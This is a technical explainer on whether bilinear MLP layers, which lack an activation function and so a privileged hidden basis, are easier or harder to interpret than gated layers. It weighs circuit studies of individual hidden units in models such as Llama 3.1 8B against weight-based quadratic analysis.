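# Whether bilinear layers are easier or harder to interpret without a privileged hidden basis

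## Hidden units, privileged bases and the layers in dispute

A bilinear layer is a neural network layer that multiplies two linear projections of its input, entry by entry, without an activation function (the fixed nonlinear curve that most layers apply to their hidden values). Most current open-weight language models use a similar layer that applies an activation function to one of the two projections before multiplying. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, disagree about whether removing the activation function helps them. Some study a network one hidden unit at a time, and without an activation function they may have no reason to expect a single unit to mean anything. Others point out that the layer then becomes an exact quadratic function of its input, which they can analyse from the weights without examining the hidden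 units.

### What the layers compute

A transformer language model turns each token of text into a vector and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both read from the residual stream, a running vector shared by every layer, and add their results to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) report in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They left MLPs out of most of their analysis because they had made much less progress with them than with attention.

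An ordinary MLP first multiplies the residual-stream vector x by a matrix that projects it to a larger hidden layer, typically four times the size. An activation function then acts on each hidden coordinate separately, and the down-projection matrix P maps the result back to the residual stream. A hidden unit, or neuron, is one coordinate of the hidden layer just before the down-projection. Each hidden unit has its own column in P, and the unit's value sets how much of that column the layer adds to the residual stream.

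A gated layer has a second upward projection, whose output it multiplies by that of the first, after the first has passed through any activation function. In the formulas below, V is the matrix that feeds the activation function, W is the second projection, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The formulas omit bias terms, but appending a fixed 1 to x restores them.

| Layer | Output | Activation function |
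|---|---|---|
| ReLU | P ReLU(Vx) | ReLU(z) = max(0, z) |
| SwiGLU | P((Wx) ⊙ SiLU(Vx)) | SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z), also known as Swish |
| GeGLU | P((Wx) ⊙ GELU(Vx)) | GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution |
| Bilinear | P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)) | none |

Suppose that for some input, one hidden unit's row of W gives 2 and its row of V gives 3. The unit's value is 6 in a bilinear layer, about 5.7 in SwiGLU and just under 6 in GeGLU. If the row of V gives −3 instead, the value is −6 in the bilinear layer, about −0.28 in SwiGLU and about −0.008 in GeGLU. In the gated layers, the V projection acts as a gate that can shrink the unit's value almost to zero. A bilinear unit has no such gate, and changing the sign of either projection flips the sign of the unit's value.

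Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, credits Dauphin and colleagues with the gated linear unit and with the suggestion to drop its activation function, which gives the bilinear layer. They had attributed that idea to a 2007 paper by Mnih and Hinton. Shazeer tried the variants as transformer MLPs. Gated layers need three weight matrices where the ordinary MLP needs two, so he cut their hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter counts equal. After 524,288 training steps, the log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.677 for ReLU, 1.648 for bilinear, 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GeGLU. The bilinear layer achieved roughly two thirds of GeGLU's improvement over ReLU without an activation function. Shazeer had no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*,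 argue from an analysis of two-layer networks that gating makes the optimisation problem better conditioned, so that training converges faster while the gap between training and test loss hardly changes.

How well bilinear layers perform in much larger models is less clear. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) points out that Shazeer's models had only around 120 million parameters. In later tests reported in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024), bilinear layers reached equal loss for equal training time and marginally worse loss for equal data. These results make the layer a serious candidate for real models, but they don't show that a large developer could adopt it without any disadvantage.

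Developers have settled on the gated versions. Lyu and colleagues describe SwiGLU as the default MLP in modern open-source language models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the main test model in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), has a gated MLP with SiLU. Alibaba's dense Qwen3 models use SwiGLU and Google's Gemma uses a GELU gate, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), a study of how to recover the weights of such layers. Companies do not publish the designs of the strongest closed models, so for outsiders "frontier-style" layers means the layers of open-weight models.

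### Two senses of a privileged basis

A basis is one of many sets of axes that can describe the same vector. Interpretability researchers usually think of a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, as a direction in a layer's activations. Looking at single coordinates makes sense only if features have some reason to lie along the axes. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues called a basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture encourages features to align with its axes, and gave ReLU as the example. Within a transformer, they counted only tokens, attention patterns and MLP hidden layers as having a privileged basis.

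The residual stream is their main example of a vector without a privileged basis. We can rotate it by a matrix R, so that x becomes Rx, and compensate by replacing W and V with WRᵀ and VRᵀ, replacing P with RP, and making the matching change to every other matrix that touches the stream. The network then computes exactly the same outputs, but every coordinate holds something different. Coordinate 17, for example, can hardly have had a special role, because a change of axes can give it any other role without changing the outputs.

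A linear hidden layer can be rotated in the same way without changing the output, since PVx = (PRᵀ)(RV)x. This can fail if the layer has an activation function. For example, ReLU turns hidden values (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate them by 45 degrees first, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ because ReLU acts along particular axes, so rotating the hidden layer can change what it computes.

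"Privileged basis" has two senses. In the architectural sense, a basis is privileged if the network's operations treat its axes differently from other directions, which one can check with algebra before any training. In the empirical sense, a basis is privileged if the features of a trained network lie along its axes, which only an experiment can show. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) stresses that architectural privilege does not guarantee empirical privilege, and treats architectural privilege as a minimum condition for asking whether a unit is interpretable.

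The second can also occur without the first. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a transformer with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates for a given token should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 after the researchers randomly rotated the same activations.

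They then looked for the cause. The effect remained when they replaced layer normalisation with a version that does not depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, so the model did not need those axes to work. Their remaining, tentative explanation was Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it rescales weight updates one coordinate at a time. This is relevant to bilinear layers because removing the activation function does not remove Adam's per-coordinate rescaling.

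Activation functions can nevertheless produce alignment by themselves. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small image autoencoders (networks that compress an image and reconstruct it) with activation functions that act along directions he chose, in one case 48 directions in a layer of 24 units. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen directions, with no bias towards the ordinary axes. He avoided other likely influences by using plain gradient descent with momentum and no normalisation. His result is compatible with the suspicion about Adam, since both the activation function and the optimiser can favour a basis, and most real models are trained with both.

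Vision networks also provide direct evidence that the choice of axes matters for later layers. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, took an image classifier with 92% accuracy and applied a random rotation to a layer's values just before the activation function. They froze that layer, retrained the ones after it, and repeated this layer by layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, which did about as much damage as giving the frozen layers random weights. In a linear network, the later layers could have inverted the rotation exactly.

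This does not mean that training finds one correct set of axes. When Brown and colleagues paired up the units of two independently trained networks as well as they could, the match did not improve with wider networks, and at most widths it was worse than the match between two untrained ones. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), however, reports that the axes of separate networks agree more than chance would predict, across different vision architectures and datasets. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because units can match better than arbitrary directions do without one network's units being a reordered copy of the other's. A unit may therefore be worth studying in one model even if it has no counterpart in another.

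### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Trying to understand an MLP one hidden unit at a time has mostly failed in language models, even though the activation function may encourage features to align with units. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues found it hard to form hypotheses about hidden units, except for some about 5% of the way through the model that responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

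The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so a network can give each feature its own. The features then interfere, because an active feature looks like a slight activation of its neighbours. This interference is tolerable when features are sparse, because sparse features are rarely active together and an activation function can filter out small amounts of noise.

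Elhage and colleagues showed this in 2022 by training a small model to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense (almost always active), the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. Two axes can't line up with five directions, so polysemantic units are unavoidable here. These toy networks don't show how much superposition a large model uses, but they show how a basis can be privileged in the architectural sense even though the features mostly don't align with it.

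Researchers responded by looking for the features themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that they train on another network's activations to rewrite each vector as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Given an activation vector a, it computes

f = g(W_enc(a − b_pre) + b_enc),

where W_enc, b_pre and b_enc are learned and g is a nonlinearity, traditionally ReLU. It then tries to rebuild a from f, under a constraint or penalty that keeps most entries of f at zero. The dictionary is much larger than the vector. The SAEs that Arora and colleagues used on Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, were eight times as wide.

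SAEs have well-known drawbacks. Their reconstruction leaves an error term that nobody can interpret, one feature may split into several, and each new SAE requires more training. Pearce and colleagues add that a dictionary of features shows which features are present but not how the weights build them from the layer's input. Much of the interest in both hidden units and bilinear layers comes from dissatisfaction with SAEs, although the two groups of researchers want different replacements.

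### The two positions

The first position is that hidden units are a good enough basis for explaining a model. Arora and colleagues argue that circuits (small sets of components that account for a given behaviour) are as sparse in hidden units as in SAE features, provided one measures the units before the down-projection. They suggest this is because the activation function privileges those axes. If they are right, hidden units should be a worse basis for explaining a layer without an activation function.

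The second position is that the weights of a bilinear layer completely describe what it computes, and its hidden units are only one of many ways to write that description. Sharkey first argued this in 2023. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) treats the privileged basis of an ordinary MLP as an obstacle, because it stops researchers from switching to whatever axes suit the features.

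So one side relies on what the other considers a defect, and the two have also studied different models. Arora and colleagues traced circuits through the gated layers of Llama, a general-purpose model trained by others. Pearce and colleagues analysed small bilinear language models of their own, with between 6 and 16 layers. When their findings differ, the cause could be the method, the type of layer or the size of the model.

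## The case for studying individual hidden units

The hidden units are part of the model, so anyone who downloads Llama 3.1 8B can compute the value of unit 8079 in layer 23 and get the same result for the same text. A researcher can set that unit to zero, double it, or compare its behaviour at two points in training without first fitting a second model. The hidden units also determine the MLP's output exactly, because the only remaining step is multiplication by the down-projection.

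SAEs lack this exactness, and their error term complicates circuit tracing. When Arora and colleagues tested SAE circuits, they followed the usual practice of including the error term whenever it scored highly enough, so part of a circuit's performance could come from a component that explains nothing. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, adds that circuits built on learned features may partly reflect the abstraction the researchers chose. Hidden units avoid this problem because the model itself computes with them.

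A fixed list of units is especially useful for studying how a model changes during training. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, looked for the hidden units that make Pythia-1B, a small open language model, continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". At several checkpoints, they estimated how many units at the subject noun they needed to control at least half of this preference. The estimate fell from about 42 units after 8,000 training steps to 21 after 18,000, and all 21 were among the earlier 42. Eighteen of the 21 were still in the set at the end of training. Each unit keeps the same index throughout training, so the researchers could compare the sets directly. With SAEs, they would have needed a new autoencoder for each checkpoint, or evidence that an old one still fitted.

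Yao and colleagues then assembled a circuit for the finished model, partly by hand. It has ten hidden units at the subject, eight at the position just before the verb, and one attention head between them. Replacing these components' values with averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Copying in their values from the sentence with the other subject moved the preference 83% of the way to that sentence's preference. The figures were similar on sentences from Wikipedia, at 73% and 82%. The researchers don't regard the circuit as the complete mechanism, but it is a very small part of the model. Pythia has ordinary MLPs with GELU activations, so small circuits of hidden units aren't limited to gated layers.

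### Automatic descriptions

Knowing which units matter is more useful if one also knows what they respond to. There are too many units for people to describe, so researchers use language models. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every hidden unit in GPT-2. The researchers released the explanations with scores and warned that they were imperfect. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all of the roughly 459,000 hidden units in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They generated 20 descriptions per unit, had another model predict the unit's activations from each one, and kept the description that gave the best predictions. They report that the results match the quality of a human expert's descriptions on automated metrics.

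Many researchers still doubt that hidden units are the right things to describe. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, start from the view that hidden units usually have no simple interpretation, and describe SAE features instead. OpenAI's project also produced some evidence for this view. Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, report that the researchers searched one layer for the directions that were easiest to explain. These directions averaged a score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's hidden units. Directions that are easier to explain therefore exist, but the researchers optimised them for the same score they used to judge them, so the result doesn't show that the model uses them.

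### Agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues first ask how few units can reproduce a behaviour, before turning to descriptions. Their main test, like that of Yao and colleagues, is subject-verb agreement. Each example is a pair of unfinished sentences whose subjects differ in number, such as "The parents", which needs "are", and "The parent", which needs "is". Three harder patterns add a phrase or clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". For each pattern, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it.

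They measured the behaviour as a difference m between two logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. Here m is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the other form. To test a circuit C, they replaced everything outside it with its average value over a dataset and calculated

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m(M) is the result for the intact model and m(∅) the result with every component averaged. Suppose the intact model favours the correct verb by 4, the fully averaged model by 0, and the model with only the circuit intact by 3.6. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.9. They also ran the test the other way round, averaging the circuit and leaving the rest alone. For a circuit that contains everything relevant, this should give a value near 0.

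There are too many possible circuits to try them all, so the researchers gave each unit an attribution score, which estimates its contribution to m, and kept the units with the highest scores. They began with integrated gradients, a standard method that multiplies the change in a unit's value between the two sentences of a pair by the average slope of m as the unit moves from one value to the other. They scored each unit separately at each token position, so a "unit" in one of their circuits is strictly a unit at a particular position in the sentence.

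With this method, circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, the coordinates that the layer adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had treated those outputs as the "neurons" and found SAE features far better. Using the hidden units, which come before the down-projection, removed most of the difference, although SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller.

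A better attribution method, relevance patching (RelP), closed the remaining gap between hidden units and SAE features. RelP uses a single slope, calculated on a simplified copy of the model that holds the effect of each activation function fixed. It needs one backward pass, while the researchers' version of integrated gradients needed ten. RelP uses the simplified copy only to choose the units, and all the final tests ran on the original model. With RelP, about 200 hidden units, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's total, gave near-perfect faithfulness, on a par with SAE features.

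The result held under several changes to the set-up. Hidden units still gave smaller circuits than the other representations when the researchers withheld the second sentence of each pair and scored units against a baseline of zero. This matters because few real behaviours come with matched sentences. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, circuits of hidden units were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. They were close in size to circuits of SAE features, and enlarging the SAE dictionary from about 16,000 features to 65,000 made little difference. The larger Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern.

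### From Dallas to Austin

The case for hidden units would be weak if it rested only on grammatical agreement, which is a simple behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier studied how Claude Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used learned features in place of the MLPs, and found one group of features for Texas and another for producing the name of a capital. Arora and colleagues repeated the study with 50 such questions on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using hidden units instead of learned features.

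For the Dallas question, they kept every unit responsible for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely answers, which gave a circuit of 257 units. They picked out 23 with informative automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match the categories from the Claude study, although the model and the kind of unit are different.

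They then steered each group by multiplying its values by a number between −4 and 4, which changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. The researchers chose the 23 units by their descriptions and the multiplier by its effect, so the experiment doesn't explain the other 234 units. It does show that some hidden units in a large model represent recognisable intermediate steps, and that changing them changes the answer in the expected way.

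The most striking unit is L23/N8079 (unit 8079 of layer 23), which belongs to the "say a capital" group. Its automatic description is the word "is" in text about state capitals. For each of the 50 questions, the researchers multiplied the unit's value by factors from 0 to 2. In most cases, changing this one unit was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

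The researchers found equally specific units for arithmetic. They ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for units whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the sum. For each of the ten digits, at least one unit separated the matching sums from the rest with an AUROC of at least 0.9, or at most 0.1 for units that counted against the answer. (AUROC is the chance that a random matching sum scores higher than a random other sum, so 0.5 means no information.) As a check, they repeated the search using the sum's remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found almost nothing except for 2 and 5, which divide 10. This suggests that the last-digit units didn't appear just because the search covered so many candidates.

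Other parts of a behaviour didn't correspond to single units. In a test with antonyms in nine languages, hundreds of units tracked the language of the prompt and dozens tracked the meaning of the word. But no single unit represented the relation "opposite of" throughout or controlled which language the model answered in.

### Too many units to read

A circuit of 257 units is small for a model with 459,000, but it is still too large for a person to understand by examining each unit. Arora and colleagues list this as their first limitation. There are many more connections to examine than units. When they pruned the connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring units for agreement, they still needed about 100,000 to get above 80% faithfulness. They also removed 12 units from their case studies by hand because these were active on every prompt and so gave no information about the task.

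The automatic descriptions often don't help much. The best unit for sums ending in 1 has an AUROC of 0.999, but its description is about the word "and" before lists. Many units also need two descriptions, one for positive values and one for negative. For example, a unit in layer 30 that is important for agreement is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. This is ordinary polysemanticity, and choosing a small circuit does not remove it.

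Some of the same researchers have since tried to automate the interpretation of units. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) first found that the eight preceding tokens are not enough to explain why a unit is active outside the first three layers of Llama, which is one reason descriptions based on nearby text fail. Their system therefore records how much every token in the prompt contributes to a unit's value, and how much the unit contributes to each candidate answer. It groups units with similar records and has a language model describe each group, although a person still chooses the number of groups.

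The researchers scored each description by how well another model could use it to predict the group's records, with 1 as a perfect correlation. On the state-capitals questions, automatic descriptions of what activates a group averaged 0.774, against 0.779 for human descriptions. For descriptions of a group's effect on the answer, the averages were 0.812 for automatic and 0.648 for human. This comparison favors the automatic descriptions, because the system writes several and keeps the one with the best score. Still, they are good enough to use. The system also found groups that the researchers could steer in a case where a prompt leads Llama to give harmful medical advice.

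A group of units may be easier to interpret than a single polysemantic one, but other researchers study the units themselves. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses one language model to propose a description of a unit and another to split that description into several independent conditions for activation. *DUNE* (2026) instead divides the unit. It sorts the texts that activate the unit by how the unit's inputs contribute, then splits the incoming weights into subunits whose sum preserves the original unit. The subunits stay tied to the model's own computation, but finding them requires processing up to about two billion tokens per model, which is less convenient than starting from a ready-made list of units.

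One problem with studying individual hidden units is that the circuits they form vary from one example to the next. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using six tasks with 1,000 examples each. They defined an example's circuit as the 10% of hidden units with the highest attribution scores, and a task's shared circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits. The shared circuit covered a median of only about 4% of an example's own circuit. When they used whole attention heads and MLP layers as the components, the shared circuit covered between 78% and 89%, depending on the attribution method.

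The 10% cut-off may exaggerate the problem because it includes between 23,000 and 35,000 units per example, most of which probably matter so little that small fluctuations can reorder them. But hidden units also recurred much less than whole components at every other cut-off Li and Subramani tried, from 1% to 30%. The small overlap is compatible with the 200-unit agreement circuits, since 4% of that many units is still roughly a thousand. A behaviour could depend on a stable core plus many minor units that change with the wording.

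The core is at least specific to its task. Zeroing a task's own circuit of hidden units reduced accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. For circuits of whole heads and layers, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The exception was the task of working out which of two people a sentence refers to, where zeroing the task's own circuit of hidden units had no effect. SAE features in Gemma 2 2B were about as specific as hidden units and only slightly more consistent between examples. The inconsistency is therefore a poor reason to choose SAE features over hidden units, though it is a reason to be careful with fine-grained circuits in general.

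### What a bilinear layer stands to lose

If hidden units work so well because of the "element-wise nonlinearity", as Arora and colleagues suggest, circuits in a layer without an activation function should need many more units. Researchers could still name, describe and steer each unit, but they would have no reason to expect a unit such as L23/N8079 to do anything more recognisable than a random mixture of units does. On this view, simplifying the layer's algebra means giving up the only parts that researchers can study without further training.

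The idea goes back to toy models that Elhage and colleagues built in 2022. Their basic model compressed its input with a matrix W and expanded it again with Wᵀ, so its output depended on W only through WᵀW, which stays the same when the hidden layer is rotated. A single row of W, which belongs to one hidden unit, therefore had no fixed meaning, and the researchers had to study WᵀW. Once they added a ReLU to the hidden layer, they could read W directly, because its entries now connected features to individual units.

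Experiments on image classifiers support studying individual units. *Network Dissection* (2017) counted how many visual concepts matched individual units in a layer of AlexNet, an early image network, then rotated the axes and counted again. The number fell as the rotation grew, so the original units matched more concepts than arbitrary directions did. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) adapts this test to compare layers with and without an activation function. Without one, rotation did not make the units of a ConvNeXt or a modified ResNet-50 less interpretable, and in one layer of the ResNet it increased the number of interpretable units. In Bird's small autoencoders, activations clustered around whichever directions the activation function privileged, which is consistent with these results.

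Circuits in bilinear layers may also be larger, even if each hidden unit has a clear meaning. When a SiLU or GELU gate makes a unit's output nearly zero on an input, the unit can be left out of the circuit for that input. A bilinear layer has no such gate, so more of its units may matter on any one input.

These arguments make the loss plausible, but none of the experiments measured it. The image layers without an activation function did not multiply two projections unit by unit, so they were not bilinear layers. The phrase "element-wise nonlinearity" is also ambiguous, since in Llama it could refer to SiLU, to the multiplication that follows it, or to both. Arora and colleagues speculate that the move to gated MLPs may have let models represent more features without giving up sparsity. Bilinear layers keep the multiplication, which may be partly responsible for any such gain.

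The comparison with MLP outputs can't settle which explanation is right, because hidden units and MLP outputs differ in more than whether their basis is privileged. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units per layer but only 4,096 output coordinates, so the hidden layer divides the same computation more finely. The down-projection also mixes the units, because almost all 4,096 entries in each unit's column of P are normally non-zero. A circuit of MLP outputs may therefore need thousands of coordinates to preserve the effect of one important hidden unit. A bilinear layer has the same kind of down-projection, so it could show a large gap between hidden units and outputs for this reason alone.

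A better control would rotate the hidden values at random just before the down-projection and build the reverse rotation into P, which changes neither the model's outputs nor the number of coordinates. If circuits made of rotated coordinates are much larger than circuits made of hidden units, the original axes must be special. Arora and colleagues did not include a rotated hidden layer in their agreement tests. Running this control on both a SwiGLU model and a bilinear one would show how much of the advantage depends on the activation function.

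No published study appears to examine individual hidden units in a trained bilinear language model. Existing work takes a different approach. Sharkey proposed bilinear layers partly to understand how a network constructs its features without listing them all. Pearce and colleagues analysed their trained language models using SAE features and the layers' weights, but did not examine whether single units were interpretable. Their models would be suitable for such a study, and they said they would share them publicly.

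## The case for reading the weights directly

The case for bilinear layers rests on the algebra of quadratic functions. Each output is a quadratic function of the layer's input, and so is any weighted sum of the outputs. Researchers can compute the coefficients of that sum from the weights, without running the model on any text or working out what individual hidden units mean.

### From one hidden unit to the whole layer

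A hidden unit in a bilinear layer has one row w in the matrix W and one row v in V. Its value is the product of two weighted sums:

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x.

Here wvᵀ is a square matrix, and its entry in row i and column j is wᵢvⱼ. If w = (1, 2) and v = (3, −1), for example, the unit computes

(x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂²,

and wvᵀ, written row by row, is [[3, −1], [6, −2]]. The coefficient 5 comes from adding the two off-diagonal entries, −1 and 6.

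Only the sum of the two off-diagonal entries matters, because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number. Replacing both entries with their average, 2.5, gives the symmetric matrix [[3, 2.5], [2.5, −2]] and leaves the unit's value unchanged for every input. The same works for any square matrix M. Its symmetric part, ½(M + Mᵀ), accounts for all of xᵀMx, and the remainder, ½(M − Mᵀ), contributes zero because its entries cancel in pairs. Symmetrisation discards only details that never affect the output, such as which row is w and which is v, and it gives a matrix with real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors.

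Now suppose a researcher wants to explain the layer's output along some direction u, such as the direction that raises the model's score for the token "Austin". Unit a adds its value times its column pₐ of the down-projection P. Its contribution along u is therefore its value times the number cₐ = u·pₐ. Adding up all the units gives

Σₐ cₐ(wₐ·x)(vₐ·x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σₐ cₐ · ½(wₐvₐᵀ + vₐwₐᵀ).

Q is the interaction matrix for the output direction u. It has one row and one column for each coordinate of the layer's input, however many hidden units the layer has. Calculating such a matrix for every output coordinate and stacking the results gives the weight tensor, a three-way array whose entry for output k and inputs i and j is

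Bₖᵢⱼ = Σₐ Pₖₐ · ½(wₐᵢvₐⱼ + wₐⱼvₐᵢ).

The interaction matrix for any direction u is then the sum of the tensor's slices, weighted by the entries of u.

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of these objects for a bilinear layer with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B. One interaction matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 17 million entries. The full weight tensor has about 69 billion entries, more than eight times the number of parameters in the whole model. The layer's three weight matrices have only about 176 million entries in total, so it makes sense to calculate each interaction matrix from them when needed, without building the full tensor.

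Without biases, the formula contains only products of two coordinates. The layer then can't respond to a single coordinate in a linear way, and it gives the same output for x and −x. Biases b and c on the two projections remove this restriction, because

(w·x + b)(v·x + c) = (w·x)(v·x) + c(w·x) + b(v·x) + bc.

A bilinear layer with biases is still quadratic, so the extra terms fit into a slightly larger Q. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because this did not harm performance, but they needed biases for an image task that required the model to compare a similarity score with a threshold.

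### Why it matters that units can be added together

The step from single units to Q works because a weighted sum of quadratic functions is another quadratic function, whose matrix is the same weighted sum of their matrices. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use the same property in autoencoders built from bilinear layers. They can add, split or compare the learned components using their coefficients, without data or a forward pass.

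Adding quadratic components can also produce a function whose contours have a different shape from those of either component. For example, x₁² + x₂² has circular contours, and x₁² − x₂² has hyperbolic ones. The difference is large only when the input has much of the first direction and relatively little of the second. The sum of two linear components is just another linear function, along a third direction.

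Ordinary MLPs lack this property. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues object to the privileged basis for this reason, writing that researchers "cannot easily work with linear combinations of neurons". This limitation is serious if superposition is common, because a feature may then lie along a mixture of 50 hidden units, and explaining it means understanding a weighted sum of 50 functions.

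Even two ReLU units show the difficulty. The sum ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has four different formulas, depending on which units are active:

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Value of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2x₁ |
| positive | negative | x₁ + x₂ |
| negative | positive | x₁ − x₂ |
| negative | negative | 0 |

No single ReLU unit computes this function, since one unit has only two regions, active and inactive. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes how ordinary MLPs with such activation functions divide their input space into flat-sided regions and apply a separate linear formula (plus a constant) in each. Twenty ReLU units with linearly independent weights create 2²⁰ regions, more than a million, whereas a weighted sum of twenty bilinear units has one formula everywhere, with one matrix of coefficients.

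The weights of a ReLU layer determine its output just as completely as those of a bilinear layer do. However, a combination of ReLU units is generally no simpler than the list of units in it, and understanding it still requires knowing which of them are active. Thousands of bilinear units can be combined into a single matrix whose size doesn't depend on the number of units. Tarasov and colleagues point out that no such representation exists for a gated layer with a nonlinear activation. One can still stack its three weight matrices into an array, but that array doesn't act on the input as a bilinear layer's weight tensor does.

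### Features that interact only in pairs

Sharkey's original argument concerns features instead of coordinates. Suppose the layer's input is a combination of a few active features, x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is a feature's direction and each a its strength. Substituting this into the quadratic formula gives

xᵀQx = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ(dᵢᵀQdⱼ).

The number dᵢᵀQdⱼ depends only on the weights and the two feature directions. It measures how strongly features i and j together push the output along u. With three active features there are six distinct numbers, one for each feature with itself and one for each pair, and with 30 active features there are 465.

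Sharkey calls this "additively pairwise" nonlinearity and places it between linear and fully nonlinear layers. Each feature in a linear layer contributes independently of the others, while in a fully nonlinear layer a feature's contribution depends on all the other active features in a way that no sum of separate terms can capture. He classes standard MLPs as fully nonlinear.

A single ReLU unit shows what this means. Let three features each be present (1) or absent (0), and let the unit compute ReLU(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − 2). It gives 1 when all three are present and 0 in every other case. A researcher who tested every feature alone and every pair would see only zeros, and would have no way to predict the result for all three. In a bilinear layer without biases, this can't happen. If f(1,2) is the output when only features 1 and 2 are present, and so on, then

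f(1,2,3) = f(1,2) + f(1,3) + f(2,3) − f(1) − f(2) − f(3).

Every term on the right of the same equation would have to be zero, so one bilinear layer can't reproduce this three-way AND, even with biases. The pairwise structure is easy to analyse because it rules out some of what an ordinary layer can compute. A network can compute these functions by stacking layers, but the combined formula is then no longer pairwise.

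Sharkey also explains the difference in terms of a "modifier vector". Applying an activation function σ to the linear projection Wx in an MLP is the same as multiplying Wx, entry by entry, by a vector m(x) with entries σ(z)/z, where z is the corresponding entry of Wx. For ReLU, m(x) consists of ones and zeros that switch units on and off. To explain why the layer produced one feature and not another, a researcher has to explain m(x), but the only general way to find m(x) is to run the nonlinear computation they are trying to explain. In a bilinear layer, m(x) is one of the two linear projections, so the contributions of separate input features to m(x) add up.

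Sharkey concludes that standard MLPs construct features in a "non-decomposable" way. This is true of exact decompositions but may not hold for approximate ones. Researchers still found small working circuits in Llama using relevance patching, which holds the effect of each activation function fixed. Such a method can identify which units matter for a given sentence, but it doesn't explain why the activation functions had the effects they did, which the bilinear formula makes explicit.

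The pairwise form also lets researchers include the MLP when they write out a small transformer as one formula. In a model with a single block, the MLP's input is the token's own embedding plus the output of each attention head. Because a bilinear MLP multiplies two projections of this sum together, its output separates into terms that combine the token with itself, the token with a head, or one head with another. Sharkey wrote out the formula for one block, taking the attention patterns as given and leaving out normalisation. He left the lengthy derivations for deeper models to the reader.

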